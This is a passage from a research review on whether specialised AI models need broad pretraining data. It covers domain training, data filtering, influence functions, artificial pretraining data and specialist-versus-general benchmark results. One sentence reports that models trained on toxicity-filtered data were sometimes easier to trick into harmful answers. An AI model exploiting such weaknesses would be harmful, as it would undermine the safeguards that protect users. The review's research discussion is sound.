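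A larger general model removes most of the specialists' advantage. With the same training compute, a single 6.7-billion-parameter model scored only 0.6% below a set of 2.7-billion-parameter specialists on question answering, and it beat the 1.3-billion-parameter specialists. The factor of 50 is therefore a poor estimate of how much data broad training wastes. The specialists do use less compute per query, but using them requires storing all 16.

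### Continued pretraining in law, medicine and accounting

An organisation can continue pretraining an existing general model on text from its own domain or on more general text. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025) compared these options using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

One study used 58 billion tokens of Portuguese web text, from which classifiers picked out 8.4 billion tokens each on law, medicine and accounting. At each model size, one model trained on all the text once, while others each trained on a single domain's text about seven times, using the same total compute. The models were tested on Brazilian professional exams and scored by the probability they gave to the correct answer letter.

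The domain-trained models scored better in all three fields at every size, but the models trained on all the text scored better on exams in other subjects. So the content of the domain text mattered, and the classifiers had not merely selected better-written pages.

In law, the specialised model's advantage in computation grew with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, the general model took 1.6 times as much training as the specialised one to reach its best score, and at 14 billion it took 4.3 times as much. Malaquias Junior and colleagues had expected the advantage to shrink in larger models, which have more room for both general and specialised knowledge.

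This ratio compares when the two models reach their own best scores, and those scores differ. The specialised model reached its best after 33.6 billion tokens at the smallest size and 12.6 billion at the largest. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives about 54 billion tokens for the general model at both sizes, close to the end of its run. The ratio therefore rose because the larger specialised model peaked earlier. That model may have learned faster or started memorising the repeated text sooner.

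The difference in legal exam scores showed no clear trend with model size. It seemed to grow with size in medicine and accounting, but suitable text was so scarce in those fields that the researchers had to accept pages only weakly related to the subject. Each trend is also based on four model sizes and one web dataset. The evidence that specialising becomes more valuable in larger models is strongest for training speed in law.

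In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining three general models on 7.3 million German medical documents. Average accuracy on medical questions rose by 6.6 percentage points for Mistral 7B and 5.8 for Qwen2.5 7B, but by only 1.6 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, which is about the size of the standard error on that model's score.

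Blending each adapted model's parameters with those of the original raised the largest model's gain to 3.0 points, still about half of what the smaller models gained. But the largest model, with 24 billion parameters, started at 72%, compared with 50% and 59% for the smaller ones, so it may have had less left to learn.

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, tracked eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters through the same kind of training. They measured accuracy on medical exams and also had another language model choose the better of two written answers. The preference scores reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for exam accuracy. With so few models, the difference falls just short of statistical significance. More detailed scores suggest that the early preference gains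 came largely from style, so these scores can rise before a model has learned much more medicine.

The gain in preference per unit of computation for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was less than a tenth of that for the smallest model. However, the larger model uses about 14 times as much computation per token, and the gain itself was roughly similar for both models. The difference is therefore weak evidence that large models benefit less.

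The smallest Qwen2.5 model finished slightly below its starting accuracy on the exams, and the largest Qwen3 model finished slightly below its starting point on preference. Only two of the eight models improved on health conversations scored against criteria written by physicians. Qwen's developers do not disclose its pretraining data, so it is hard to tell whether that data already covered most of what the models could learn from the medical text.

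### Runs without a broad stage

The continued-pretraining experiments all start with a broadly trained model, and the mixing experiments always include general text. These experiments can show which combination works best, but not whether a developer could do without broad training data. A few other runs come closer to testing that.

In one case, when data was plentiful, small Python models did better trained from scratch than starting from broad pretraining. But the Python files contained English comments and function names, so the data was less narrow than "Python" suggests.

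Seto and colleagues also tried leaving out the shared stage. With 16 clusters and 1.3-billion-parameter models, this was much worse than splitting later or never splitting, but each specialist got only 7.5 billion of the 120 billion tokens. With two clusters and 90 billion tokens, each specialist could have 45 billion of its own, and a longer shared stage mostly raised the loss unless the clusters were very similar. Models with 125 million parameters, trained for a long time for their size, also did better with no shared stage than with no split.

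The specialists that started from scratch may therefore have failed mainly because they had too little data. If broad text had supplied something they could not learn from their own clusters, longer training should not have removed the advantage of broad pretraining. However, each cluster was a sixteenth of a huge web dataset and was far broader than Python or chemistry.

Code Llama, a family of coding models from Meta, is evidence on the other side. According to Malaquias Junior and colleagues, its developers found that continuing from the general model Llama 2 worked better than training the same kind of network on code from scratch. But Llama 2 had already trained on 2 trillion general tokens, four times the 500 billion tokens of code used for the 7-billion-parameter version. The result shows that a general model is a good starting point for someone who already has one. To test whether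 the breadth itself helped, the developers would have had to train the code-only model on another 2 trillion tokens of code.

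## Which parts of the broad data a narrow skill depends on

Comparing a model that had broad pretraining with one that did not measures the combined benefit of all the broad data, but does not show whether that benefit came from recipes, textbooks or source code. Researchers have three ways to find out. They can remove one kind of data and train the model again. They can estimate which training documents most influenced a particular answer. Or they can begin training on artificial sequences that have structure but contain no facts about the world, and measure how much less real text the model then needs.

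### Taking a subject out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. They wanted models without knowledge useful for biological weapons, and used less dangerous facts about viruses and laboratory methods as a stand-in. Their strictest filter discarded any document containing at least two of 6,178 scientific terms, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it judged harmless. Other text replaced what the filter removed, so all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

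| Test | No filter | Strictest filter | Milder final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Removed biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

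Random guessing would score 25% on either biology test. The filtered models scored about that when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. They did better on the multiple-choice version, perhaps because the options gave clues. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original question set. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

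Filtering had little measured effect on general ability. The strictest filter lowered MMLU scores by 1.7 points, and the milder one avoided most of that loss. But the milder filter also raised LAMBADA scores by 7 points, which removing virology is unlikely to explain. If scores can move that much for other reasons, these tests could easily miss a small loss of general ability.

The filtered models also answered biology questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They had not learned the facts, but they could still find them in an unfamiliar abstract, a skill they must have learned from other text. The test was easy, though, because O'Brien and colleagues designed the questions so that a non-expert could answer them with the passage in hand.

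### What happens to neighbouring subjects

Medicine and biology overlap much more than virology and everyday common sense do. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared discarding whole documents with filtering individual medical tokens, which they either replaced with a placeholder or left visible without training the model to predict them.

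To reach the same loss on medical text as the largest model trained with hidden tokens, an unfiltered model would need about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Discarding whole documents had a smaller effect, a factor of about 30, presumably because medical passages remained in documents about other things.

So a model with more than a billion parameters learned very little medicine from training on everything else. The factor of 7,000 depends on the choice of test, because Rathi and Radford removed unrelated words from the medical text before measuring the loss, which left mostly specialised vocabulary. But the filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

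On multiple-choice questions, the models with token filtering did slightly worse in biology than the unfiltered model, but their scores in other sciences and in non-scientific subjects did not noticeably change. Rathi and Radford also varied the share of tokens they removed between 3% and 50% in models with 521 million parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, removing whole documents harmed biology more than removing tokens did. Some of the harm to neighbouring subjects therefore comes from coarse filtering, which also removes biology that appears in the same documents as medicine.

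Protein data can be divided more cleanly, because databases label each protein by the organism it comes from. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Their widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, which together made up 4.8% of the entries.

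At every model size, the filtered model's loss on non-viral proteins stayed within 0.008 of the unfiltered model's. Filtering raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss on viral proteins by 0.161. Making the models larger did not compensate for the missing data. Maiwald and colleagues tested how closely the models' rankings of mutations by effect matched laboratory measurements. The table shows how much the rank correlation improved between the smallest and largest models when the filter removed the viral proteins but not their relatives.

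| Proteins | Improvement without filter | Improvement with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

The dependence was narrow even within viruses. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the 650-million-parameter model got worse mostly on those families. Retroviruses accounted for about 77% of the damage in the 3-billion-parameter model, counting only families with enough test sequences. The unfiltered models also predicted this family best, so they had the most performance to lose on it.

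Some ability carried over from other proteins. Filtering harmed predictions of how mutations affect a viral protein's fitness more than predictions of how they affect its stability, probably because stability depends on the chemistry of folding, which viral proteins share with all others. Further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins also raised the filtered model's correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, although the unfiltered model improved too and still had a much higher correlation. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes could be due to chance.

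These studies suggest that a specialised subject can be removed from the training data with little harm to most other subjects, and that the most closely related subjects are at risk mainly where the boundary between them and the removed subject is unclear. In both studies that varied model size, the gap on the removed subject was larger for larger models. Later training on the missing material can restore the removed knowledge.

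These experiments remove roughly a twentieth to a tenth of the data and show that a model can do without virology. They don't show that it could have learned virology without everything else, which is what a developer who wants a narrow system needs to know. Rathi and Radford's largest cut, half of all tokens, raised the loss on the subjects they wanted to keep.

Filtering also seems to work differently for habits than for facts. O'Brien and colleagues describe two other studies in which models trained on data with toxic text filtered out were sometimes easier to trick into giving harmful answers. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge and can arise without those documents. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the earlier finding that a model's disposition towards users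 extends across subjects. Other methods keep a subject separate by confining it to parameters that developers can later delete.

### Tracing an answer to its documents

Retraining a model to test every document would cost far too much. *Influence functions* estimate the result instead. Suppose that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss, and that a developer now gives one document $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The best parameters shift slightly, by about $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L_z$, where $\nabla L_z$ is the gradient of the loss on that document and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The loss on an answer $q$ then changes by about

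$$-\epsilon\,\nabla L_q^\top H^{-1}\nabla L_z$$

If this is negative, the document makes the answer more likely. Without $H^{-1}$, the formula would be the same comparison of gradients that determines whether training on one task helps another. $H^{-1}$ corrects for some parameter changes affecting the loss on the rest of the training data more than others. For a language model, $H$ would have billions of rows, so researchers have to approximate it.

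*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence estimates to compare factual questions with reasoning questions. Factual answers drew on documents that contained the fact, while answers that required reasoning drew on documents that showed how to carry out the procedure. To find the slope of a line, for instance, a model would benefit from pages that work out the slopes of other lines.

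Recalling facts and carrying out procedures seem to need different data. A model is unlikely to state a fact it has never seen, however much else it has read. But it can learn a procedure from any document that demonstrates it, so useful examples for a model specialized in mathematics could be scattered across physics homework, accounting guides and program code. Broad data would then help such a model because it contains many demonstrations, and most of the facts in it would be incidental.

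An influence estimate predicts the effect of a small change to a finished model. If a thousand pages teach the same procedure, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, even if removing all of them would leave the model unable to answer. The estimate can also miss documents that mattered early in training, such as those that taught a prerequisite skill the model now uses everywhere.

A skill can also depend on only part of a document. Rathi and Radford cite work showing that influence varies substantially from token to token within a document. They note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from short quotations in English pages. Classifying those pages by subject would not have identified them as a source of French.

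### Whether code teaches reasoning

Program code is an obvious source of procedures, because each program spells one out. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes pretraining on code as highly effective, probably because code is built from nested, reusable parts, and cites a 2024 study by Petty and colleagues. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) lists other properties that researchers have credited, including logical consistency and less ambiguity than ordinary language. To separate these properties, its experiments alter the code in instruction data, which developers use after pretraining. The changes include removing whitespace, shuffling comments and rewriting programs as pseudocode.

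A more recent paper, *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), found that including code in pretraining lowered scores on most of the tests it reports outside programming. It compares mixture-of-experts models trained with and without code on the same total number of tokens. The models without code were much worse at programming. But including code lowered scores by 2.11% on PIQA and 2.39% on HellaSwag, and it lowered the average score on harder mathematics tests by 14.38%. Scores on two easier mathematics sets changed little (+0.4% and −3%).

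With a fixed budget, removing code makes room for more of everything else, including mathematics. The result therefore shows that code was less useful for mathematics than the text that replaced it, not that models learn nothing about reasoning from code. To test whether code helps with reasoning, the experimenters would have to add it while keeping the other data the same, ideally with a control that adds an equal amount of ordinary text instead. For someone planning to train a mathematics specialist, the fixed-budget comparison is more practical, and it suggests that code is a poor substitute for mathematics.

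*The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports how test scores varied with the share of code across nine pretraining mixtures. For models with 1 billion parameters, more code went with lower scores on HellaSwag (a correlation of −0.94) and PIQA (−0.77). The correlations for tests of social reasoning and general common sense were positive but weaker, between 0.24 and 0.51.

With nine mixtures, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. So there is reasonably good evidence that code displaces physical common sense, but only weak evidence that it helps social reasoning. The share of code ranged from 25% to 45%, so these results don't show the effect of adding a little code to a mixture that has none. A small amount could help even if replacing more text with code does harm.

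The losses on physical common sense have a simple explanation, which *The Magic Correlations* also suggests: code rarely describes the physical world. Physical common sense depends on a great many everyday facts, though it may look like reasoning. A model needs to read about cups, ladders and wet floors to know how they behave.

### Structure without facts

Artificial data offers a cleaner test than code because researchers can generate sequences that have a precise structure and no subject matter. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on one of four simple formal languages (sets of strings that follow exact rules) before training them on ordinary English.

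| Rule | Example | Effect on later learning of English |
|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket, all closed | ((())) | Helped |
| Several types, properly nested | ([{}]) | Helped |
| Several types, allowed to cross | ([{])} | Helped most |
| A string followed by its copy | 123123 | Did not lower the loss |

To continue any of the bracket strings correctly, the model has to keep track of which brackets are still open. Predicting English text also requires keeping track of earlier words. In "the keys that he left on the table are missing", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", seven words earlier.

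Hu and colleagues' main experiments used models with 160 million parameters and about 665 million tokens of English. Training first on roughly 30 million tokens of crossing brackets gave the best result and lowered the later loss on English more than the same amount of extra English did. Too much training on even a useful formal language did harm. Random strings raised the loss, so the structure mattered and not just the additional training.

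In a larger test with 1-billion-parameter models, the model trained first on brackets matched one trained on about 1.6 billion tokens of English alone, using 33% fewer tokens in total. It was also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models on a wider range of artificial tasks, such as sorting a list, removing duplicates or merging two lists. They then trained the models on real data and measured how much less of it the models needed because of the artificial data. The last column is this reduction divided by the number of artificial tokens.

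| Real data | Tokens without artificial data | Artificial tokens | Real tokens saved | Saved per artificial token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 655 million | 2.1 million | 45% | about 140 |
| Code with comments | 1 billion | 2.1 million | 33% | about 160 |
| Mathematics exercises | 1.6 billion | 10.4 million | 14% | about 20 |

By comparison, Hernandez and colleagues' results implied that replacing one character of Python took about 170 characters of English text. The measurements differ too much for an exact comparison, but a small amount of well-chosen structured data seems able to replace a much larger amount of ordinary text.

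Before the real training began, Jiang and colleagues replaced the numbers representing each token with random ones and kept only the rest of the network, so the artificial data could not have taught the models any vocabulary. In smaller experiments on algorithmic tasks, the benefit disappeared when they shuffled the artificial sequences, which kept the same tokens but destroyed their order. It also mostly disappeared when they scrambled the trained weights within each layer, so the improvement didn't come merely from starting with weights of a convenient size.

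Different tasks taught different skills. Training on nested brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98% at retrieving an item from a long list. Training on a cellular automaton, in which a row of bits changes step by step according to a fixed rule, helped with adding numbers written in reverse. Artificial languages therefore supply different kinds of structure, and a developer would still need to work out which kinds a target skill requires, as with the prerequisites in the parity experiments.

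The benefits lasted through later training on language and programming tasks. A model with 124 million parameters solved a few short Python problems after an artificial warm-up and ordinary training on code, but the same model without the warm-up solved none in up to 80 attempts per problem. This result is evidence of a real difference in ability, though at a very low level.

The percentages may not hold for large models. A 45% saving on 655 million tokens is about 295 million tokens, and Hu and colleagues' 33% saving on 1.6 billion is about 530 million. If artificial data saves a fixed number of tokens, roughly that many, it would shorten a trillion-token training run by well under 0.1%. The percentage could stay large if artificial data instead makes the model learn more efficiently throughout training. Jiang and colleagues still found clear improvements with 1.3 billion parameters and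 with up to 10.5 billion tokens, but that is too little training to show which would happen at the scale of current models.

### Replacing breadth with structure

A model specialised in one subject seems to need the facts of that subject, some facts from the most closely related subjects, and general abilities such as keeping track of what came earlier and following a procedure. It doesn't seem to need facts from distant subjects. The evidence is strongest for facts, because researchers have removed them and retrained the models at up to 6.9 billion parameters. For procedures, the evidence comes from influence estimates and from artificial data in models of at most 1.3 billion parameters.

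Jiang and colleagues came close to testing whether structure can fully replace breadth. They warmed up a small model on artificial data and then trained it only on Java code without comments, so it never saw broad text. It predicted Java better than a model trained on Java alone, but they did not compare it with a model trained on broad text before Java. If the warmed-up model did as well in that comparison, a Java specialist would have little need for broad text.

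Even then, the result would apply only to predicting code. A user who asks a programming assistant to split a restaurant bill or schedule nurses' shifts assumes that it knows what a tip or a night shift is, which it will not learn from sorting lists and matching brackets. A specialist model therefore needs less everyday knowledge when more of its work arrives already written in the specialised form.

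## Specialist and general models compared on the same tasks

The experiments described so far changed a model's training data and kept most other things fixed. Comparisons between finished systems are less controlled, but they include much stronger models and directly test whether a specialist can match a general model at the specialist's own task.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison can show that breadth itself helps only if it rules out other advantages. The specialist and general models should have used the same amount of training computation or, if the question is about the cost of running them, be the same size. They should have had the same data for the target task, since otherwise the better model may have trained on more examples of it. They should also be tested under the same conditions, including the number of attempts and whether they can run programs.

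The hardest condition to check is that the general model had no specialist training of its own. A company that calls its model general may still have trained it on a hundred thousand programming problems, and companies rarely publish such details. None of the comparisons below meets every condition, so it matters whether each unmet condition favours the specialist or the general model.

### Programming contests

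OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system specialised for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students, with a later general model. Automatic tests grade solutions to six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants can earn part of a problem's points by solving easier versions, called subtasks.

OpenAI built the specialised system, o1-ioi, by giving the general model o1 more reinforcement learning on programming and designing a strategy for choosing what to submit. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask and grouped those that gave the same outputs on test inputs it had also generated. It then ranked the groups, using a learned score and the errors their programs made, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem.

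The general model, o3, had no such strategy. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that took the most computation to produce. The table also gives ratings on Codeforces, a website that ranks competitive programmers.

| System | Codeforces rating | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, without the strategy | 1807 | 156 |
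| o1-ioi, with the strategy | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal required about 360 points. During training, o3 had learned on its own to write a slow but simple program and check the fast one against it. OpenAI concludes that such methods made the hand-built strategy unnecessary.

But o3 also had much more training computation than o1 and more recent training data, and OpenAI does not say how much of its reinforcement learning was on programming. The newer general model could therefore have beaten the older specialist even if breadth contributed nothing. Specialisation clearly helped when the systems were built on the same model, with training adding 134 points to the Codeforces rating and the strategy adding another 407.

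Hand-built strategies have remained useful since then. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reached the gold-medal level at IOI 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. The strategy was to generate many programs, group them by behaviour and choose which to submit.

Several of the same NVIDIA researchers then specialised the models themselves. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) started from two general models, Nano (30 billion parameters) and Ultra (550 billion). They collected 22,000 contest problems, had a stronger general model write solutions, and trained their own models to imitate them. The table gives scores on IOI 2025 with a single attempt at each problem.

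| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nano, general | 21.7% |
| Nano, specialised with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's solutions | 48.5% |
| Ultra, general | 45.5% |
| Ultra, specialised with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's solutions | 50.7% |
| Ultra, specialised with GLM-5.2's solutions | 59.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, general | 55.3% |
| GLM-5.2, general | 66.0% |

The specialised Nano model did slightly better than a general model 18 times its size, which is good evidence that specialising helps when model size is limited. But every specialist scored below the general model it had learned from. (On LiveCodeBench Pro, another set of contest problems, both models trained on DeepSeek's solutions outscored DeepSeek.) Imitation produced most of Nano's improvement, raising its score to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning added only 1.8 points. Without imitation first, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the general Nano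 model only to 24.9%. So much of these specialists' skill came from general models, both the ones they started as and the ones they imitated.

During IOI 2026, a specialised Ultra system with its own submission strategy scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The system worked under the contest's limits on time, submissions and internet access, but it was not an official entrant, the IOI did not supervise the run, and it used up to 760 GPUs. Ficek and colleagues compare it with GLM-5.2 only on single attempts at the previous year's problems. A general model with the same strategy and hardware might have done as well or better.

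Specialised training works well here because two decades of programming contests have produced thousands of problems with tests that grade programs automatically. All of these systems still started from language models, and contest problems are written in ordinary language.

### Olympiad mathematics

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. People first translated the problems into a formal language in which a program can check every step of a proof, and some solutions took days. In 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini and an experimental general model from OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit.

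The two kinds of system overlap, however. Google trained its 2025 model further on mathematical reasoning and gave it a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. AlphaProof's specialised training was possible because the proof checker could grade unlimited practice without error, but much of the practice material came from a fine-tuned version of Gemini, a general model, which translated a large supply of problems into the formal language.

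### Genomes, satellite images and forecasts

Narrow training does much better on some tasks that involve no language. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) compared specialised foundation models with supervised models in genomics, satellite imaging and the forecasting of time series, such as hourly measurements. Developers pretrain a specialised foundation model on a large amount of data from one field, such as many genomes, and then fine-tune it for a particular task. They train a supervised model from scratch on the examples for a single task.

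These foundation models are trained on one whole field, so they are not general in the way that GPT or Gemini is. Comparing them with models trained on a single task in that field tests the value of breadth within the field.

For genomics and satellite images, Xu and colleagues began with standard convolutional networks, which detect patterns in small neighbourhoods of the input. They used an automatic search to set the size of each neighbourhood and the spacing of its points, and a second search to set the training settings. They then trained the resulting network on the task's own data.

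For time series they used linear autoregression, a method about a century old, which predicts each value as a weighted sum of the values before it:

$$\hat y_t=c+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i\,y_{t-i}$$

The only parameters are the weights $\phi_i$ and the constant $c$. Existing software usually considers at most about five earlier values, but Xu and colleagues allowed up to 512, which gives up to 513 parameters. They chose $p$ by minimising the Bayesian information criterion, $k\ln n-2\ln\hat L$, where $k$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of data points and $\hat L$ is the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. The first term increases with each added parameter, so adding one lowers the criterion only if it improves the fit enough.

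| Field | Best foundation model | Its size | Tuned supervised model | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genomics, average score | 0.725 | 1.9 million | 0.761 | up to 10.5 million |
| Satellite images, average score | 78.80 | 337 million | 77.85 | up to 32.4 million |
| Time series, average error (lower is better) | 0.538 | 5 million | 0.551 | up to 513 |

In genomics, the supervised models beat all ten foundation models, including one with 2.5 billion parameters, mostly because of their high scores on one group of tasks. In satellite imaging, three of the eleven foundation models scored higher than the supervised models. Xu and colleagues write that tuned autoregression matches or outperforms every open-source foundation model for time series, but in their own table, four of the nine have a lower average error. The largest difference was only 2.4%, even though the autoregression has just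 513 parameters.

The way the test was run may have favored the supervised models. For satellite images, Xu and colleagues did their own fine-tuning of the foundation models and got lower scores on older benchmarks than the original developers had reported. They also searched over network designs for the supervised models on every task. The results cover models available in late 2024, so newer ones may do better.

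The supervised approach remained competitive when each task had only a fifth of its usual data. One foundation model beat it in satellite imaging, one in time series and two in genomics. Pretraining should matter most when a task has few examples, as it did for Python, but a fifth of a large dataset may still be plenty.

These tasks suit narrow training because each has a fixed kind of input and output, has enough labelled examples or past measurements, and doesn't require the model to interpret a user's instructions.

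### Games and driving

Some systems need no examples from people at all. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with a separate network for each game. For each position, the network gives a probability $p_a$ to every move $a$ and predicts the result $v$. A search then looks ahead from that position, guided by these predictions, and produces better move probabilities $\pi_a$. Once the game is over and its result $z$ is known, training reduces

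$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi_a\ln p_a$$

along with a small penalty on large weights. The first term improves the network's prediction of who will win, and the second moves its choices towards those of the search. The next search starts from better predictions and so finds better moves still.

Self-play requires a perfect simulator. The rules of chess provide one because they determine the position after every move and who has won, so the system can practise as much as its developers' computing budget allows. Self-play also keeps the problems from all being too hard, because a beginner plays another beginner and wins about half the time, and the opponent gets harder only as the player improves. An AI that writes software has no equivalent source of practice, since there are no complete rules for what a user will ask for or whether the result will satisfy them.

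Driving is an intermediate case. Michaud and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of a system that does not need text, and developers can collect huge amounts of driving data and build simulators. But in 2024, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described EMMA, an experimental driving model built on Gemini. They hoped to use what the general model had already learned about the world, which might help in unusual situations, such as a police officer directing traffic around an accident. Michaud and colleagues could still be right that a car can do without broad text, but driving is no longer a clear example of a field that has no use for general models.

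### A puzzle solver with seven million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model is perhaps the most striking recent specialist. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) built it to solve Sudokus, mazes and ARC-AGI's coloured-grid puzzles. Her paper, *Less is More*, won first place in the 2025 ARC Prize paper awards, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The model keeps a current answer $y$ and a set of working notes $z$, both stored as lists of numbers. Given the question $x$, it updates the notes six times and then the answer once, using the same small network $f$ for both:

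$$z\leftarrow f(x,y,z)\ \text{(six times)},\qquad y\leftarrow f(y,z)$$

It does this three times in each improvement step and takes up to 16 steps. Each step is as deep as a 42-layer network, but the model has far fewer parameters to fit because it has only two layers.

On very hard Sudokus, one version of the model got 87.4% right after training on only 1,000 puzzles. Three general models from early 2025 solved none, but they had to reason in words. A general model that can run code could write a short program to search for the solution. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers lowered accuracy because a bigger network overfitted the small dataset. Narrow training went together with a design suited to each puzzle. The version that was best at Sudoku solved none of the mazes, while a version with a different kind of layer solved 85.3% of the mazes and 74.7% of the Sudokus.

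The next table gives the scores that Jolicoeur-Martineau reported in October 2025 on two generations of ARC-AGI puzzles.

| System | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not disclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok 4, thinking | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

The small model beat several well-known general models when it came out, though not Grok 4. Two months later, ARC Prize (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model it had verified, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. As in programming, a newer general model soon scored far higher, but the specialist is still very good for its size. It trained in about three days on four GPUs.

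A program can make many valid versions of each ARC puzzle by recolouring, rotating or shifting the grids. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained the Tiny Recursive Model on 1,000 versions of every puzzle. At test time, the model solves 1,000 versions and gives the most common answers. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a version of the model that the ARC Prize organisers had released. It scored 40% with this voting and 29.25% with a single try. The model improves its answer over repeated steps, but the later steps added little, since accuracy with voting was already 38.25% after the first.

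Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that the model cannot solve a puzzle without its correct identifying label, which the model turns into a list of numbers learned during training. When they replaced the correct labels with a blank or random one, accuracy fell from 40% to zero, even though the model still received the same grids. They suggest that the numbers for each label act as a stored program for that puzzle, which the rest of the network carries out.

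The small model needs to train on a new puzzle's example grids before it can attempt the puzzle, whereas a general model can read those examples in its prompt. This is fair because the training never includes the answers to the test grids. But the small model has learned something closer to a way of quickly learning one puzzle at a time than to a general ability to solve puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of the test, puts the solver in unfamiliar game-like environments where it must act to find out what to do. The Tiny Recursive Model cannot take part without a redesign, since it only turns one grid into another. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the general model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a \$26,000 run with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% in a \$19,000 run with software that let it keep more of its earlier reasoning.

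Specialist models still have an advantage on cost. The winning entry in ARC Prize's 2025 contest scored 24% on private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at \$0.20 per puzzle. Claude Opus 4.5, a general model, got about one and a half times as many puzzles right, but at \$2.20 per puzzle it cost eleven times as much.

### Whether general models are bundles of specialists

General models may owe some of their wins to narrow training. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for AI developers. Each environment teaches a particular skill, such as using a web browser or making a financial model in Excel. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the progress on benchmarks to "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" to write questions and worked answers that target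 the abilities the benchmarks measure.

Patel mainly argues against the belief that AI will soon learn as people do. He takes developers' spending on rehearsing software with their models as a sign that the models generalise poorly, since a person doesn't have to rehearse every piece of software before starting a job. His example is a biologist judging whether a dot on a slide is a certain kind of cell. A developer could train a model to do that, but it would not be worth doing for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then again for the next small task.

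The objection also weakens the argument for breadth. If a general model is good at spreadsheets because its developer bought thousands of spreadsheet exercises, its success is little evidence of the value of training on Roman history. Michaud and colleagues claim that the best systems are general, but this would then partly reflect a business decision to put many specialists into one product.

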